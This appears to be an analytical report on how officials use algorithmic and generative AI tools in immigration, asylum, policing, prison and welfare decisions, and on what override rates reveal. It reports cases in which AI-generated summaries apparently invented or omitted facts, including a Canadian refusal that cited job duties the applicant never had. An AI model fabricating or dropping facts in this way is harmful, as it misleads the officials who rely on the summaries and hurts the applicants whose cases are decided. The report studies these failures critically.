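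The tool is still in use. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Ministry of Foreign Affairs* listing, which records a change in February 2026, now gives its name as "Information Supported Processing", which drops the word "decision" from the earlier name.

### Flags that point to a problem

Ratings affect how closely an officer reads the whole application. A flag directs the officer to something specific in it, usually something bad. The Dutch system produces a "hit" when the ministry's records contain information about the applicant, the applicant's employer, or the person sponsoring the visit, so an applicant can attract attention because of somebody else's history.

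Britain's tool for detecting sham marriages is a harsher example, as a red result could lead to interviews and house visits. The Home Office withdrew the original version after the Public Law Project, a legal charity, threatened to sue, and has since replaced it with another algorithm. *New report*, published in October 2026 by the digital rights group Open Rights Group, lists a tool now in use that flags possible sham marriages red or green.

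A flag can lead to a refusal even when it turns out to be wrong. Suppose software looks for forged bank statements among 1,000 visa applicants, 50 of whom have sent one. It flags 40 of those 50, along with 95 honest people. Officers check the bank statements and correctly clear all 95, but they read those files much more closely than the others. If close reading turns up some arguable weakness, such as a vague itinerary, in 30% of honest applications, and quick reading does so in 10%, officers now have possible grounds to refuse about 29 of the 95 people instead of about 10. Any refusal letter will cite that weakness and won't mention the bank statement that prompted the closer reading.

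The flags in this example also caught 40 forgeries, many of which a hurried officer would have missed, so an agency that stopped using flags would let in more people who lied. A fairer complaint is that flags tend to be one-sided. A tool that searches only for signs of abuse won't alert an officer that the applicant came home a week early from a previous trip. Britain's streaming tool at least counted evidence of past compliance in an applicant's favour.

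Having different people investigate a flag and decide the case also helps. IRCC says it doesn't send the results of its fraud-pattern tool directly to deciding officers. If a flagged bank statement proves genuine, the deciding officer doesn't need to know it was flagged.

### Making agreement easier than disagreement

A screen's design can favour one answer even when the advice stays the same. Some of the clearest documents on this concern Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), an enforcement tool used by the British Home Office. IPIC applies fixed rules to the records of people who may have no right to remain in the country and recommends a next step, such as preparing someone for removal. It would break a strict refusal bar because it recommends action against people, but a visa system that complied with the bar could use the same screen design.

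A caseworker can accept a recommendation without explanation but must choose a reason from a menu to reject it. According to training guides quoted in Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), caseworkers handling removals also have 5 days to change an acceptance and 20 days to change a rejection. Privacy International, a campaign group that obtained the guides through freedom of information requests, calls these features "design nudges" that encourage caseworkers to approve recommendations with little scrutiny.

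The group is right about the explanations. Choosing from a menu takes only a few seconds, but the caseworker must also be ready to defend her choice, which isn't a worry if she accepts. The effect is likely to be strongest in doubtful cases. The difference in deadlines is weaker evidence, because the Home Office may just want to act on accepted cases quickly. Still, it leaves more time to change a rejection to an acceptance than the reverse.

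The Home Office sensibly asked caseworkers why they rejected recommendations, because, as the guides explain, the reasons help staff find faults in the rules or the data. But a caseworker who wrongly accepts a recommendation has also encountered a fault, and she is not asked for a reason.

An internal evaluation of the pilot found that caseworkers accepted a larger share of recommendations than under the previous system. Privacy International treats this as a sign of rubber-stamping, but it could equally mean that IPIC picked more suitable cases. The evaluation also found that staff who rejected a recommendation chose "not listed" as their reason disproportionately often. Either the menu left out their real reasons, or they picked the option that required the least thought.

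When a tool never recommends an outcome, caseworkers may rarely choose it. A related tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, helped caseworkers review the GPS tracking of people on immigration bail. It recommended keeping someone on an ankle tag or moving them to a handheld tracker, but it never recommended ending the tracking and generated no standard form for doing so. The guides did tell caseworkers to consider whether tracking was proportionate at all. Between May and August 2023, when the Home Office used the tool in every quarterly review, it ended tracking in about 16 of 1,768 reviews (0.9%).

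A caseworker who thought someone didn't need to be tracked had to say so outside the form, though perhaps nearly everyone did need to be. Quality checks also seem to have favoured tracking. The guides suggest that a checker could send back a decision to remove an ankle tag, but could only give feedback on a decision to keep it on. The Home Office says it dropped the tool in August 2023 for lack of evidence that it saved time, although solicitors have a letter from May 2024 that refers to an automated recommendation.

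The Home Office had already answered the general criticism of IPIC in a freedom of information dispute, recorded in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024). It said that IPIC only makes recommendations, that staff are "encouraged to reject" unsuitable ones and that it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. Accepting a recommendation doesn't put it into effect, because someone still has to enter the action in the main casework system. The department denied that IPIC does any profiling and said that the tool doesn't recommend whether to grant or refuse an application, or whether to grant bail.

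The absence of targets and the extra step before anything happens both count in the department's favour, but neither removes the difference in effort between accepting a recommendation and rejecting one. Privacy International also points out that the department's own data protection assessment accepted that IPIC involves profiling.

The ICO accepted the Home Office's description and let it withhold the remaining details. That freedom of information ruling didn't decide whether caseworkers' reviews were meaningful under data protection law, which is the subject of a complaint Privacy International filed on August 18, 2025. The group wants an enforcement notice to stop the Home Office from processing personal data with the two tools. Despite its headline, Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* describes only the complaint, not an investigation.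 Privacy International's page on the case, *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, gives no outcome. Open Rights Group listed IPIC as in use in October 2026.

### When influenced decisions become training data

As with Canada's model, software retrained on officers' decisions can reproduce their harshness. If an earlier version caused some of that harshness, that version's influence can continue after it is replaced, because the next version may count the extra refusals as evidence that those applicants are risky.

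In the two-country example, officers refused 16% of the intensively checked group and 6% of the other. A model trained on those decisions would rate the first nationality as nearly three times as risky, which would give the agency statistical support for continuing to check that group intensively. If nothing else changed, the gap would stay about the same, but it would grow if higher scores brought still more checks. If officers then caught 180 of the unqualified applicants in the first group and only 40 in the second, the refusal rates would be 18% and 4%.

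None of this requires machine learning. According to Bolt, the Home Office regularly updated its streaming tool using feedback from visa officers. The Dutch ministry builds its profiles by analysing past applications. Such feedback can correct a bad rule if officers notice it is bad. The Istanbul office updated the tool more often than the Croydon office did, but its staff seemed to trust the process less.

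Automated approvals can distort the data too. In the example of 10,000 applications, software wrongly approved 40 people. If the agency adds all 4,000 automated approvals to its training data without an officer's review, the next model will learn from those 40 mistakes as if they were correct decisions. IRCC can catch some of these errors through its blind daily sample of automated approvals.

Data on travellers' behaviour are an improvement on officers' opinions, and Britain's streaming tool did include data on people who broke their visa conditions, but such data exist only for people who were granted visas. In the two-country example, officers granted 840 visas in the intensively checked group, 40 of them to people who didn't qualify, and 940 in the other group, 140 of them to people who didn't qualify. If everyone who didn't qualify went on to break the rules, the breach rates would be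 about 5% and 15%. A model trained on breaches would therefore rate the second nationality as about three times as risky as the first, while a model trained on refusals would rate the first as riskier.

Both models would be wrong, because the groups were equally risky from the start. To discover that, the agency would have to run the same checks on a random sample of applicants from each country.

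## What happens when AI writes the case summary or the reasons?

An officer who doubts a risk score can check it against the evidence in the applicant's file. A summary is harder to check because the officer reads it instead of that evidence. For example, the retired teacher from Nairobi has a house and a husband in Kenya, and her file shows both even if software gives her a high risk score. But if software reduces the file to half a page and leaves out the house, the officer has no reason to suspect that the teacher has one.

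Lawyers who examined Britain's asylum tools for Open Rights Group made a similar distinction in March 2026. In an opinion quoted by the Electronic Immigration Network, they wrote that the tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" instead of indexing or organising existing material. A search tool can waste an officer's time by sending her to the wrong page of a transcript, but it can't misreport what the applicant said, as a generated summary can.

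### Inventions, omissions and ready-made reasons

An invented fact is the easiest of these failures to catch. If a summary states that the teacher's daughter is paying for the trip, when the teacher is paying for it herself, the officer can check the claim against the file. A page reference would cut that check to a few seconds.

When a summary omits a fact, the officer has nothing to check against the file. She would have to read the whole file to find the omission, so the summary would save her no time. Every summary leaves most things out, and a detail that looks trivial can be very important. In an asylum interview, a passing remark about a date may explain why two parts of someone's story seem to conflict. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) warns that omissions may affect outcomes in ways that are neither transparent nor predictable, partly because a language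 model's output depends on the instructions it receives.

Reasons can also mislead even when every fact in them is correct. Suppose an officer refuses the teacher on a hunch and asks software to write the explanation. The software writes a fluent paragraph citing her lack of foreign travel and her modest pension, which could be grounds for refusal. Those facts match the file, but they weren't this officer's reason, and nobody weighed them against her house and husband before refusing her.

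### Britain's asylum tools

The Home Office uses two generative AI tools in asylum cases. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool (ACS) condenses interview transcripts, which can run to more than 50 pages. Asylum Policy Search (APS), which works like a chatbot, finds and summarises the department's policy notes when an officer asks about conditions in a claimant's country. Both run on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so newer models might make fewer mistakes.

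The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports small pilots of both. In the ACS pilot, officers logged 334 cases with the tool and a comparison group logged 95 without it. Officers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies the time fell from about 72 minutes to 49. Many presumably still read much of the transcript. Some described the summary as a refresher, which is the safest way to use one, because an officer who already knows the interview can notice mistakes.

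The designers left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot technically simple, which made the summaries harder to check than necessary. Some officers said the missing references took away much of the time saving. Of the 26 people who answered the survey, only 42% thought the summary gave them the right amount of information, and 23% (about six people) weren't fully confident in it.

The Home Office found no effect on the quality of decisions. Reviewers upheld a similar proportion of the decisions sampled from each group and didn't attribute any of the failures to the tool. None of the officers interviewed thought the summary had influenced their decisions, but officers can't easily judge how they were influenced by something a summary left out.

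A bigger problem with this result is that specialists checked every summary before officers saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore provides almost no evidence on whether officers would notice a bad summary.

In the APS pilot, officers logged 270 cases with the tool and 214 without it. The tool saved an average of 37 minutes a case, about 25 of them while writing the decision. Users said it gave enough information and references for 82% of queries, and 79% of those surveyed trusted it to represent the policy notes accurately. Only 54% said they would keep using it, and some saw no advantage over searching the notes themselves.

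Officers are supposed to open the full policy note as well. This is a useful safeguard because the original is easy to find and the same note applies to many claimants. It also helps officers catch missing exceptions, which are particularly dangerous omissions. For example, if the police in some country generally protect people from gangs, except in one region, a summary that leaves out the exception could lead an officer to refuse someone from that region.

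### What happened after the rollout

The Home Office gave all asylum decision-makers Asylum Policy Search (APS) from July 2025 and Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) from April 2026, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, which Open Rights Group published in October 2026 after a six-month investigation. The group found that departmental experts had checked just 0.3% of the summaries ACS generated between April and July.

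The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that experts checked 203 summaries, against an estimated 70,000 cases. In the first assessment, 22% of the summaries failed, and 30 of the 56 examined at a second stage also failed. Open Rights Group puts the second-stage failures at 15% of the whole sample and notes that both rates are well above the pilot's 9%.

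The comparison with the pilot is shaky, because the Home Office hasn't made clear what counts as a fail. The stages are also hard to interpret, because the second assessment included 56 summaries but only about 45 had failed the first. Even the lower failure rate of 15% is bad, because it would mean more than 10,000 faulty summaries in four months if the sample was representative. Some of the faults may have been trivial, and officers may have caught others by reading the transcript.

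A random sample of 203 is large enough to estimate a 22% failure rate to within about six percentage points, but it does not protect the claimants whose summaries no expert read. Open Rights Group overstates the problem when it says ACS has no quality assurance, since the sampling is a form of it. However, officers now receive the kind of summary that specialists removed during the pilot.

APS gets even less scrutiny. Open Rights Group found no quality check on the text APS generates, and Anna Turley, the minister for border security and asylum, confirmed in August that testing had ceased.

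The Home Office says AI doesn't decide asylum claims. In a written answer carried in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, it said it had designed both tools so that officers couldn't use either one alone to decide a claim. It also set up an inbox for officers' feedback on APS.

That reply doesn't address the main criticism. An officer can make a decision entirely by herself and still base it on a summary that omits the claimant's best evidence. Feedback is also much better at exposing invented facts than omitted ones, because officers can report only the mistakes they notice.

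The person most likely to notice an error in an AI summary is the claimant, who knows what she said in the interview. But Open Rights Group found that the Home Office doesn't tell claimants when AI has summarised their case. According to a legal opinion the group commissioned, denying people the chance to correct inaccurate summaries of their personal data may breach the UK GDPR. No court has ruled on this question. The group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools and commission an independent audit, which the department doesn't plan to do.

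It is also unclear whether the tools have made the asylum system faster. Open Rights Group calculates that the monthly average of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision was 29% longer. Staffing or a different mix of claims could explain both changes, so they don't show that the tools slowed the work. But a saving of 23 minutes a case hasn't obviously improved either figure.

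### Kémy Adé's refusal

In February 2026, IRCC refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing who was working at McMaster University in Ontario. The refusal letter stated her duties didn't match the Canadian work experience she had claimed. According to *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026), the duties in the letter included wiring control circuits and building robot panels. Adé had never done this work or claimed to.

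IRCC disclosed in the same letter that it had used generative AI. The Toronto Star, which broke the story, believed this was the first time the department had done so in an immigration refusal. *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, a summary by haroldbasset on the technology site Slashdot, quotes the newspaper's account of the disclaimer, which stated that an officer had verified all generated content and that generative AI had not made or recommended the decision.

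Adé's lawyer, Luka Vukelic, thinks the software hallucinated, or made up, the duties in her job description. He told the Star that he couldn't understand how any human being could have made the decision, and that he would love to see what the officer saw. IRCC replied that a human officer had decided the case and that generative AI had played no role in the decision-making, according to Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian's permanent residence application* (2026). That article relays the Star's report but gets Adé's nationality wrong.

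Vukelic may be right, but that reply doesn't establish where the duties came from. Moving2Canada (2026), an immigration advice site, reports that IRCC had referred to a completely different occupation code from the one Adé used. Someone may have entered the wrong code, and the software may then have accurately described the occupation listed under it. The text could also have come from another applicant's file. The software's inputs and output would help show which explanation is right.

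Whatever the cause, the human check failed on an easy case. An officer could see without knowing any immunology that a university researcher probably doesn't build robot panels. Either nobody compared the text with Adé's application, or somebody did and missed an obvious mismatch. Adé could spot the mistake only because the invented duties appeared in the letter. If the summary had instead left out one of her real duties, the error would have been much harder to catch, and she might not have been able to detect it from the letter.

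Vukelic asked IRCC to reconsider, and by early April it had reopened the file. That gives Adé another decision, not necessarily an approval.

On April 14, in the Senate of Canada's *Question Period* (2026), a senator asked Pierre Moreau, the government's representative in the Senate, what would stop AI mistakes from harming qualified applicants. He answered that AI helps to sort files but makes no final decisions. Pressed on whether sorting errors could deny someone a human review, he said his understanding was that "they are not triaging people", although IRCC describes its own visitor visa models as triage.

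The department's statements on generative AI are also hard to reconcile. It told New Canadian Media that officers may not use generative AI when deciding an application, but its briefing for the minister lists summaries among the department's uses of the technology. In early 2026, IRCC also gave staff an internal chatbot for writing, summarising and analysis, though the reported facts don't show whether it was involved in Adé's refusal.

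These positions are consistent only if summarising an application isn't part of deciding it. IRCC takes that view in its AI strategy, which classes "creating summaries" and "producing documents" as low-risk administrative tasks outside the decision-making process. This is reasonable for a summary of an applicant's emails about a change of address, but not for a summary of her job duties when the officer has to decide whether those duties qualify. A summary that leads the officer to believe that Adé wires control circuits can result in a refusal even if no tool recommends one.

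### A quotation from a case that doesn't exist

On November 3, 2026, the Federal Court overturned a decision by the Immigration and Refugee Board, the tribunal that decides refugee claims in Canada. The board had withdrawn a Hungarian man's refugee status in December 2024, after learning of a harassment case against him in Hungary. He says his former police colleagues invented the allegation. The legal question was whether harassment counted as a serious crime, which would have excluded him from refugee protection.

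The board member quoted the Federal Court as saying that Canadian courts had "consistently held" that it did. The member gave no reference, and Justice Angus Grant found no such quotation in the court's rulings. *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports that Grant would have forgiven a missing reference or an accurate paraphrase, but this quotation appeared to settle the central question in the case.

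The government's lawyer had also noticed the error and called it a typo, according to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence fantôme à la SPR* (2026). Grant rejected that explanation. He did not know how the quotation had come about or, more importantly, what part it had played in the member's thinking, and he concluded that the quotation made the decision unreasonable. He also criticised the member for ignoring the man's actual sentence, reportedly 180 hours of community service, and sent the case to a different decision-maker.

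Nobody showed that AI was involved, and the question never came up in court. Fake citations have become a familiar sign of generative AI, but people misquoted cases long before it existed. The man's lawyer, Peter Ivanyi, told Mach that he doubted AI was involved. He thinks the member misread some of the extensive case law the government had supplied. The board says it directs members not to use AI when writing decisions.

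A Quebec case from the same year had better evidence of AI use. An arbitrator in a dispute over a healthcare contract based his reasoning on authorities that were invented or led to unrelated cases. Mondaq's *Delegating To AI* reports that the judge annulled the award, finding that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and abdicated his role of reviewing the result.

Fake citations are easy to look up. A false statement about an applicant's savings may be just as damaging, but only someone with access to her file can check it.

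### Can software draft a refusal without recommending one?

The strong form of the refusal bar forbids software to recommend refusal. Software that drafts a refusal before the officer has decided is effectively recommending one. Drafting both an approval and a refusal for every applicant would avoid that problem, though the officer might still be drawn to the more persuasive letter.

If an officer has already read the file, decided to refuse and noted her reasons, software that tidies up her wording does not recommend a decision. It could still change her meaning, but she knows what she meant and can correct it.

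The difficult case is an officer who clicks "refuse" and lets software find the grounds. This complies with the wording of the bar on automated refusal, because she chose the outcome first. But she was supposed to choose it by weighing the evidence, and the software has supplied reasoning she should have done herself.

An officer who has to write her own reasons may discover that she doesn't have good ones, and AI drafting also removes that check. Suppose half the applicants in a group don't qualify. Working alone, an officer can write a convincing refusal for 90% of the unqualified applicants and 30% of the qualified ones. When she can write one, the chance that the applicant doesn't qualify rises from 50% to 75%. Now suppose software can write a convincing refusal for every unqualified applicant and 95% of the qualified ones. A convincing refusal then raises the chance only to about 51%.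 The software's letters may read better, but they provide almost no evidence that the refusals are right.

These figures are invented, but an agency could measure the real ones. It could use its software to draft refusals for applicants whom officers had approved, mix them with drafts for applicants whom officers had refused, and test whether experienced officers with access to the files could tell them apart.

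Quebec court guidelines let judges use generative AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, but not to draft their reasons or assess evidence, according to Lee (2026) in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*. The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges, similarly forbids them to delegate decisions to a computer program but lets them delegate proofreading and dictation, according to Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence In Public Decision-making*.

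Those rules don't bind visa officers, who decide far more cases and write much shorter reasons. Officers also had shortcuts before generative AI, including the standard refusal text in Chinook. A tool that drafted reasons from the file might produce something more informative than a stock paragraph. But a stock paragraph is easy to recognize, whereas a generated letter that mentioned the teacher's pension and her daughter's address would look as if someone had read her file, even if nobody had.

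Software could help an officer test her reasons instead of writing them for her. She could write two sentences explaining why she intends to refuse the teacher, and the software could then search the file for evidence against that explanation and cite the pages. If it pointed her to the deeds of the house in Nairobi, she would have to address them before sending the letter. If it found nothing, she would still need to check the file, because the software might have missed the deeds as well.

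## How often do officials depart from a tool's output in real agencies?

An override rate alone can't establish whether people remain in charge of a tool, because it doesn't show whether officials changed the right decisions. Agencies sometimes cite overrides as evidence of human control, and critics cite low override rates as evidence that it is missing.

Suppose a tool recommends approving or refusing each of 1,000 benefit claims and gets 50 wrong. Clara overrides exactly those 50, so every claimant gets the right decision. David overrides 50 claims at random. On average he corrects 2 or 3 errors and reverses 47 or 48 correct recommendations, leaving about 95 wrong decisions. Both have an override rate of 5%. Eva never overrides the tool and looks like a rubber stamp, but she leaves 50 errors, about half as many as David.

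As before, let *p* be the chance that the software is wrong and *c* the share of its errors that the official catches. If *q* is the share of correct outputs that she changes, her override rate is

*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *q*

Clara catches every error the tool makes and never changes a correct output, so *c* is 1 and *q* is 0. David catches 5% of the errors and changes 5% of the correct outputs, so both are 0.05. If an agency publishes only the override rate, outsiders cannot tell Clara from David.

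The direction of an override also matters. If a wrongful refusal costs $10,000 and a wrongful grant $2,000, as in the earlier example, overriding recommended refusals does more good than harm when more than one in six of the overrides is right. For overrides of recommended approvals, more than five in six must be right.

### Poland's job centres

In 2014 Poland's job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three profiles. A person's profile determined what help they could apply for. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas, the software used 24 pieces of information, eight from registration and the rest from an interview. Staff had to match people's answers to a list of options, such as the 22 for the main obstacle to finding work.

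About two-thirds of people went into the second profile, which received the most resources. Around 30% went into the third, for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction. In theory they could apply for some help, but local offices had little to offer, so being placed in the third profile often amounted to a refusal.

Clerks could reject the software's result, but early statistics suggested they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. The main reason was a lack of time to consider the decision in detail, but clerks also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change. The rules also made it difficult to change a person's category, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society.

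In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% thought the system should change. Automation bias, or too much faith in the software, therefore seems a poor explanation for much of the clerks' acceptance of its results. A clerk can think a result is wrong and still accept it because changing it is slow or risky.

The figure may also understate the clerks' discretion. AlgorithmWatch reports that the computer's result was effectively final in many offices, while elsewhere staff treated it as one part of a wider assessment or adjusted decisions to suit the unemployed person. A clerk who wanted someone in the second profile could also have chosen the interview answers to get that result, and would then have had nothing to override.

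Nobody seems to have established how many of the profiles were wrong. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, gathered statistics from 100 labour offices and interviewed officials and unemployed people. It recommended a right of appeal, which the profiling law didn't provide. In 2018 Poland's constitutional court ruled against the system on the narrower ground that parliament should have specified what data the system used, and the government decided to scrap it by December 2019.

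### VioGén, Spain's domestic violence tool

Police in most of Spain use VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. When a woman reports violence, an officer fills in a form and the software assigns one of five risk levels, which determines how much protection she gets. If the level is too low, she is wrongly denied protection, much as someone might be wrongly refused a benefit.

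The usual figure for VioGén is that officers keep the automatic score in 95% of cases. Eticas, which audits algorithms, reports this figure in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) but took it from a 2014 thesis. Spain introduced a new version of the form in 2019 and a new protocol in June 2025, under the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), so the figure may no longer describe what officers do.

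Officers may raise a score but not lower it. Martínez Garay (2025) explains in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, a study she coordinated at the University of Valencia, that they may raise it to account for circumstances the form doesn't cover. The rule is sensible if leaving a woman unprotected is much worse than protecting her unnecessarily. But officers can't correct a score that is too high, so the override rate reflects only cases where they judged the score too low.

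Raising a risk score gives police more work. Under the rules Eticas describes, they must reassess extreme-risk cases within 72 hours, high-risk cases within 7 days, medium-risk cases every 30 days and low-risk cases every 60 days. An officer who moves a woman from low to medium risk doubles the number of routine reassessments in her case. At the end of 2021, about 87% of active cases were in the two lowest levels. VioGén's designers set the thresholds partly to match the resources available for protection.

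Even so, 5% isn't obviously too few scores to raise. Martínez Garay describes a study of 407 cases in which VioGén gave 211 women its lowest rating. Three of them reported new violence within three months. If officers had raised 5% of those 211 ratings, about 11 women would have received extra protection, more than three times the number who reported another attack, but those 11 might not have included the three. More women may also have been attacked again, since three months is a short time and some women don't report repeat attacks.

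The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes the case of Lobna Hemid in Madrid. The risk assessment tool VioGén rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. The article also reports that VioGén has reduced repeat attacks overall.

It is often hard for an officer to improve on the software's score, because both rely mainly on what the woman has just told the police. She may be in shock, afraid of making the man angrier or unsure whether she wants to leave him. Two police officers told the Valencia researchers that almost every item on the form requires judgement, such as deciding whether a man's jealousy is excessive. The officer may therefore have already put most of what they know into the form before the score appears.

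Since 2019 the software has also raised some scores automatically. If a separate scale detects a high risk of homicide, the software moves the case from one of the two lowest levels to medium or high. These corrections don't count as overrides by officers, although they may prevent the same mistakes.

Eticas infers from the 95% figure that officers are delegating their judgement to the system. That may be right, but the figure doesn't establish it. Better evidence comes from a study Eticas cites, which found that officers relied more on automated ratings when the pandemic increased their workload.

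Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, argues that blame discourages officials from contradicting the software. They have to justify doing so and are blamed if things go wrong, whereas if they follow the software they can attribute the failure to it. The argument is plausible, but he supports it with documents and theory instead of new measurements. It also fits VioGén's initial assessment imperfectly, because one of his examples is an officer blamed for an attack after lowering an alert level, and officers can't lower the score from that assessment.

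### RisCanvi, Catalonia's prison tool

Catalan prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate several risks, including the risk that a prisoner will reoffend or break the conditions of temporary leave. Staff reassess each prisoner every six months, and the full version has 43 items. About 100 of the 750 people who work with RisCanvi daily are "validators", who decide whether its risk level fits the information that colleagues entered.

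Jordi Camps, who runs rehabilitation services for the Catalan government, has given two figures for how often staff agree with the tool. He says in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* that the result matches the validators' decision in 95% of cases, "if not more". He told El País that staff change the result in only 1% of cases (Pascual, 2021, *RisCanvi*). The statements are compatible, but they leave a wide range for the rate of changes, from 1% to 5%. Neither article gives the period or number of cases behind its figure.

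RisCanvi's mistakes clearly outnumber the overrides, unlike in the Spanish police example. An official 2014 evaluation found that the tool had rated 77% of the prisoners who reoffended as medium or high risk, and 57% of those who didn't reoffend as low risk. Both articles misreport the 77% as the share of higher-risk prisoners who reoffended. AlgorithmWatch also cites a later analysis of the same data that found 82% of the predictions of reoffending were wrong.

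Together these figures imply that about 11% of prisoners reoffended, or about 109 in every 1,000. The tool would have rated 25 of those 109 as low risk, and 383 of the 891 who didn't reoffend as medium or high risk. Its rating therefore wouldn't have matched the outcome for about 408 people. Even if staff changed 50 ratings and got every one right, they would have corrected only about one in eight of these mismatches.

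Most of those 408 ratings weren't mistakes that a validator could have spotted. A prisoner with a medium risk of reoffending often won't reoffend, and the rating may still have been reasonable. But the low override rate can't mean that the tool almost always predicts correctly.

Validators may have little information that the tool lacks. The 43 items already include colleagues' judgements of a prisoner's impulsiveness, hostility and family support. Carlos Castillo, a computer scientist who has studied RisCanvi, told Pascual that people given the same items predict about as well as the algorithm. A validator who looks only at those items has little reason to think she can predict better than the algorithm.

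A prison can also accept a RisCanvi rating without making the decision it seems to imply. A high-risk prisoner may still get temporary leave, perhaps for a shorter period or with an electronic tag. Prison treatment boards make many of these decisions. *Las Juntas de Tratamiento en prisión* (2025), which draws on decision data and 18 interviews, describes the boards' wide discretion and notes that little is known about how they use it.

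Some prisoners have no current rating, so an agreement rate of 95% or 99% doesn't cover them. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had no risk assessment* (2025) reports that 7,302 prisoners were involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022. At the time, 5,785 of them had no valid assessment, because staff hadn't done one or the last one had passed its six-month limit.

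### Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies and concluded that most research suggests people can't reliably provide the oversight such policies require. Poland fits that conclusion well, but the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is one of the best counterexamples.

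When someone reports that a child may be at risk, a hotline worker decides whether the county should investigate. The worker has the caller's account of what happened and, since 2016, a score from 1 to 20 that software calculates from county records. The highest scores lead to an investigation unless a supervisor agrees to an exception.

For a time, a technical fault made the software miscalculate some of its inputs, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions had changed after the county introduced the tool, so they weren't simply ignoring it.

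This is much better evidence than an override rate because the researchers could independently identify wrong scores. But it doesn't show that workers noticed the fault. They may have relied on the call and the family's records, which happened to agree better with the correct score. Workers also missed some errors. A permanent flaw in the model, such as overrating the risk in poor families, might be harder to catch if workers shared the same assumption.

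In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng and colleagues (2022) examined four years of decisions at the hotline and interviewed workers. If the software had decided alone, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. Workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. According to the Associated Press, the research found that workers disagreed with the scores about a third of the time.

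The 20-point gap comes from a hypothetical policy, because the county never let the software decide alone. A smaller gap doesn't prove that workers made better decisions about individual children, and the study's results on accuracy were less clear. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, two of whom helped develop the tool, reported that some racial gaps narrowed after the county introduced it. The two findings could both be right, since workers with the tool may treat families more equally than either the software would alone or workers did without it.

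Researchers can also measure what happens to the children. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial elsewhere in the United States that randomised whether child-protection workers saw a risk score. Children had fewer hospital visits for injuries when workers assessed their cases with the score. Avoiding injury matters more to a child than whether the worker agreed with the software, but the trial tested a different tool and its result may not apply to Allegheny.

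### Judges in Kentucky and Virginia

In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Judges were supposed to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail unless they had a reason not to. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson 2018) studied the effect using data on more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and over time judges drifted back towards their old habits.

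The return to old habits shows that judges remained willing to depart from the recommendations, but it doesn't show whether they were right to do so. Missed court dates and new offences both rose after the reform, which may have given some judges a reason for caution. The study compares periods before and after a law that also changed other things, so it can't fully isolate the score's effect.

Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for a moderate-risk Black defendant than for a similar white one. The judges' departures from the tool widened a racial gap, whereas workers' departures in Allegheny County narrowed one. An agency that reported only how often officials disagreed with the tool would miss this difference.

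In a later paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared cases in which Kentucky judges received a recommendation with similar cases in which they didn't. A lenient recommendation made them more lenient in borderline cases. She suggests that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because they could point to it if someone they released committed a violent crime.

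Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing people convicted of some nonviolent felonies, partly to identify those who could safely avoid prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores, but found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

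Judges also systematically gave young defendants more lenient sentences than their scores suggested. The software rated young people as risky because they are more likely to reoffend, but judges have long considered youth a reason for leniency because young people may be less culpable. These departures look like errors if the only aim was to prevent reoffending, but many could be correct if a sentence should also reflect how much someone deserves punishment. An agency therefore has to decide what its officials are supposed to achieve before it can count good and bad overrides.

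### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial of a tool that helps judges decide whether to require cash bail. The judge received the tool's risk scores and recommendation in some cases but not in others. Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (2023) and found that providing the scores and recommendation had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

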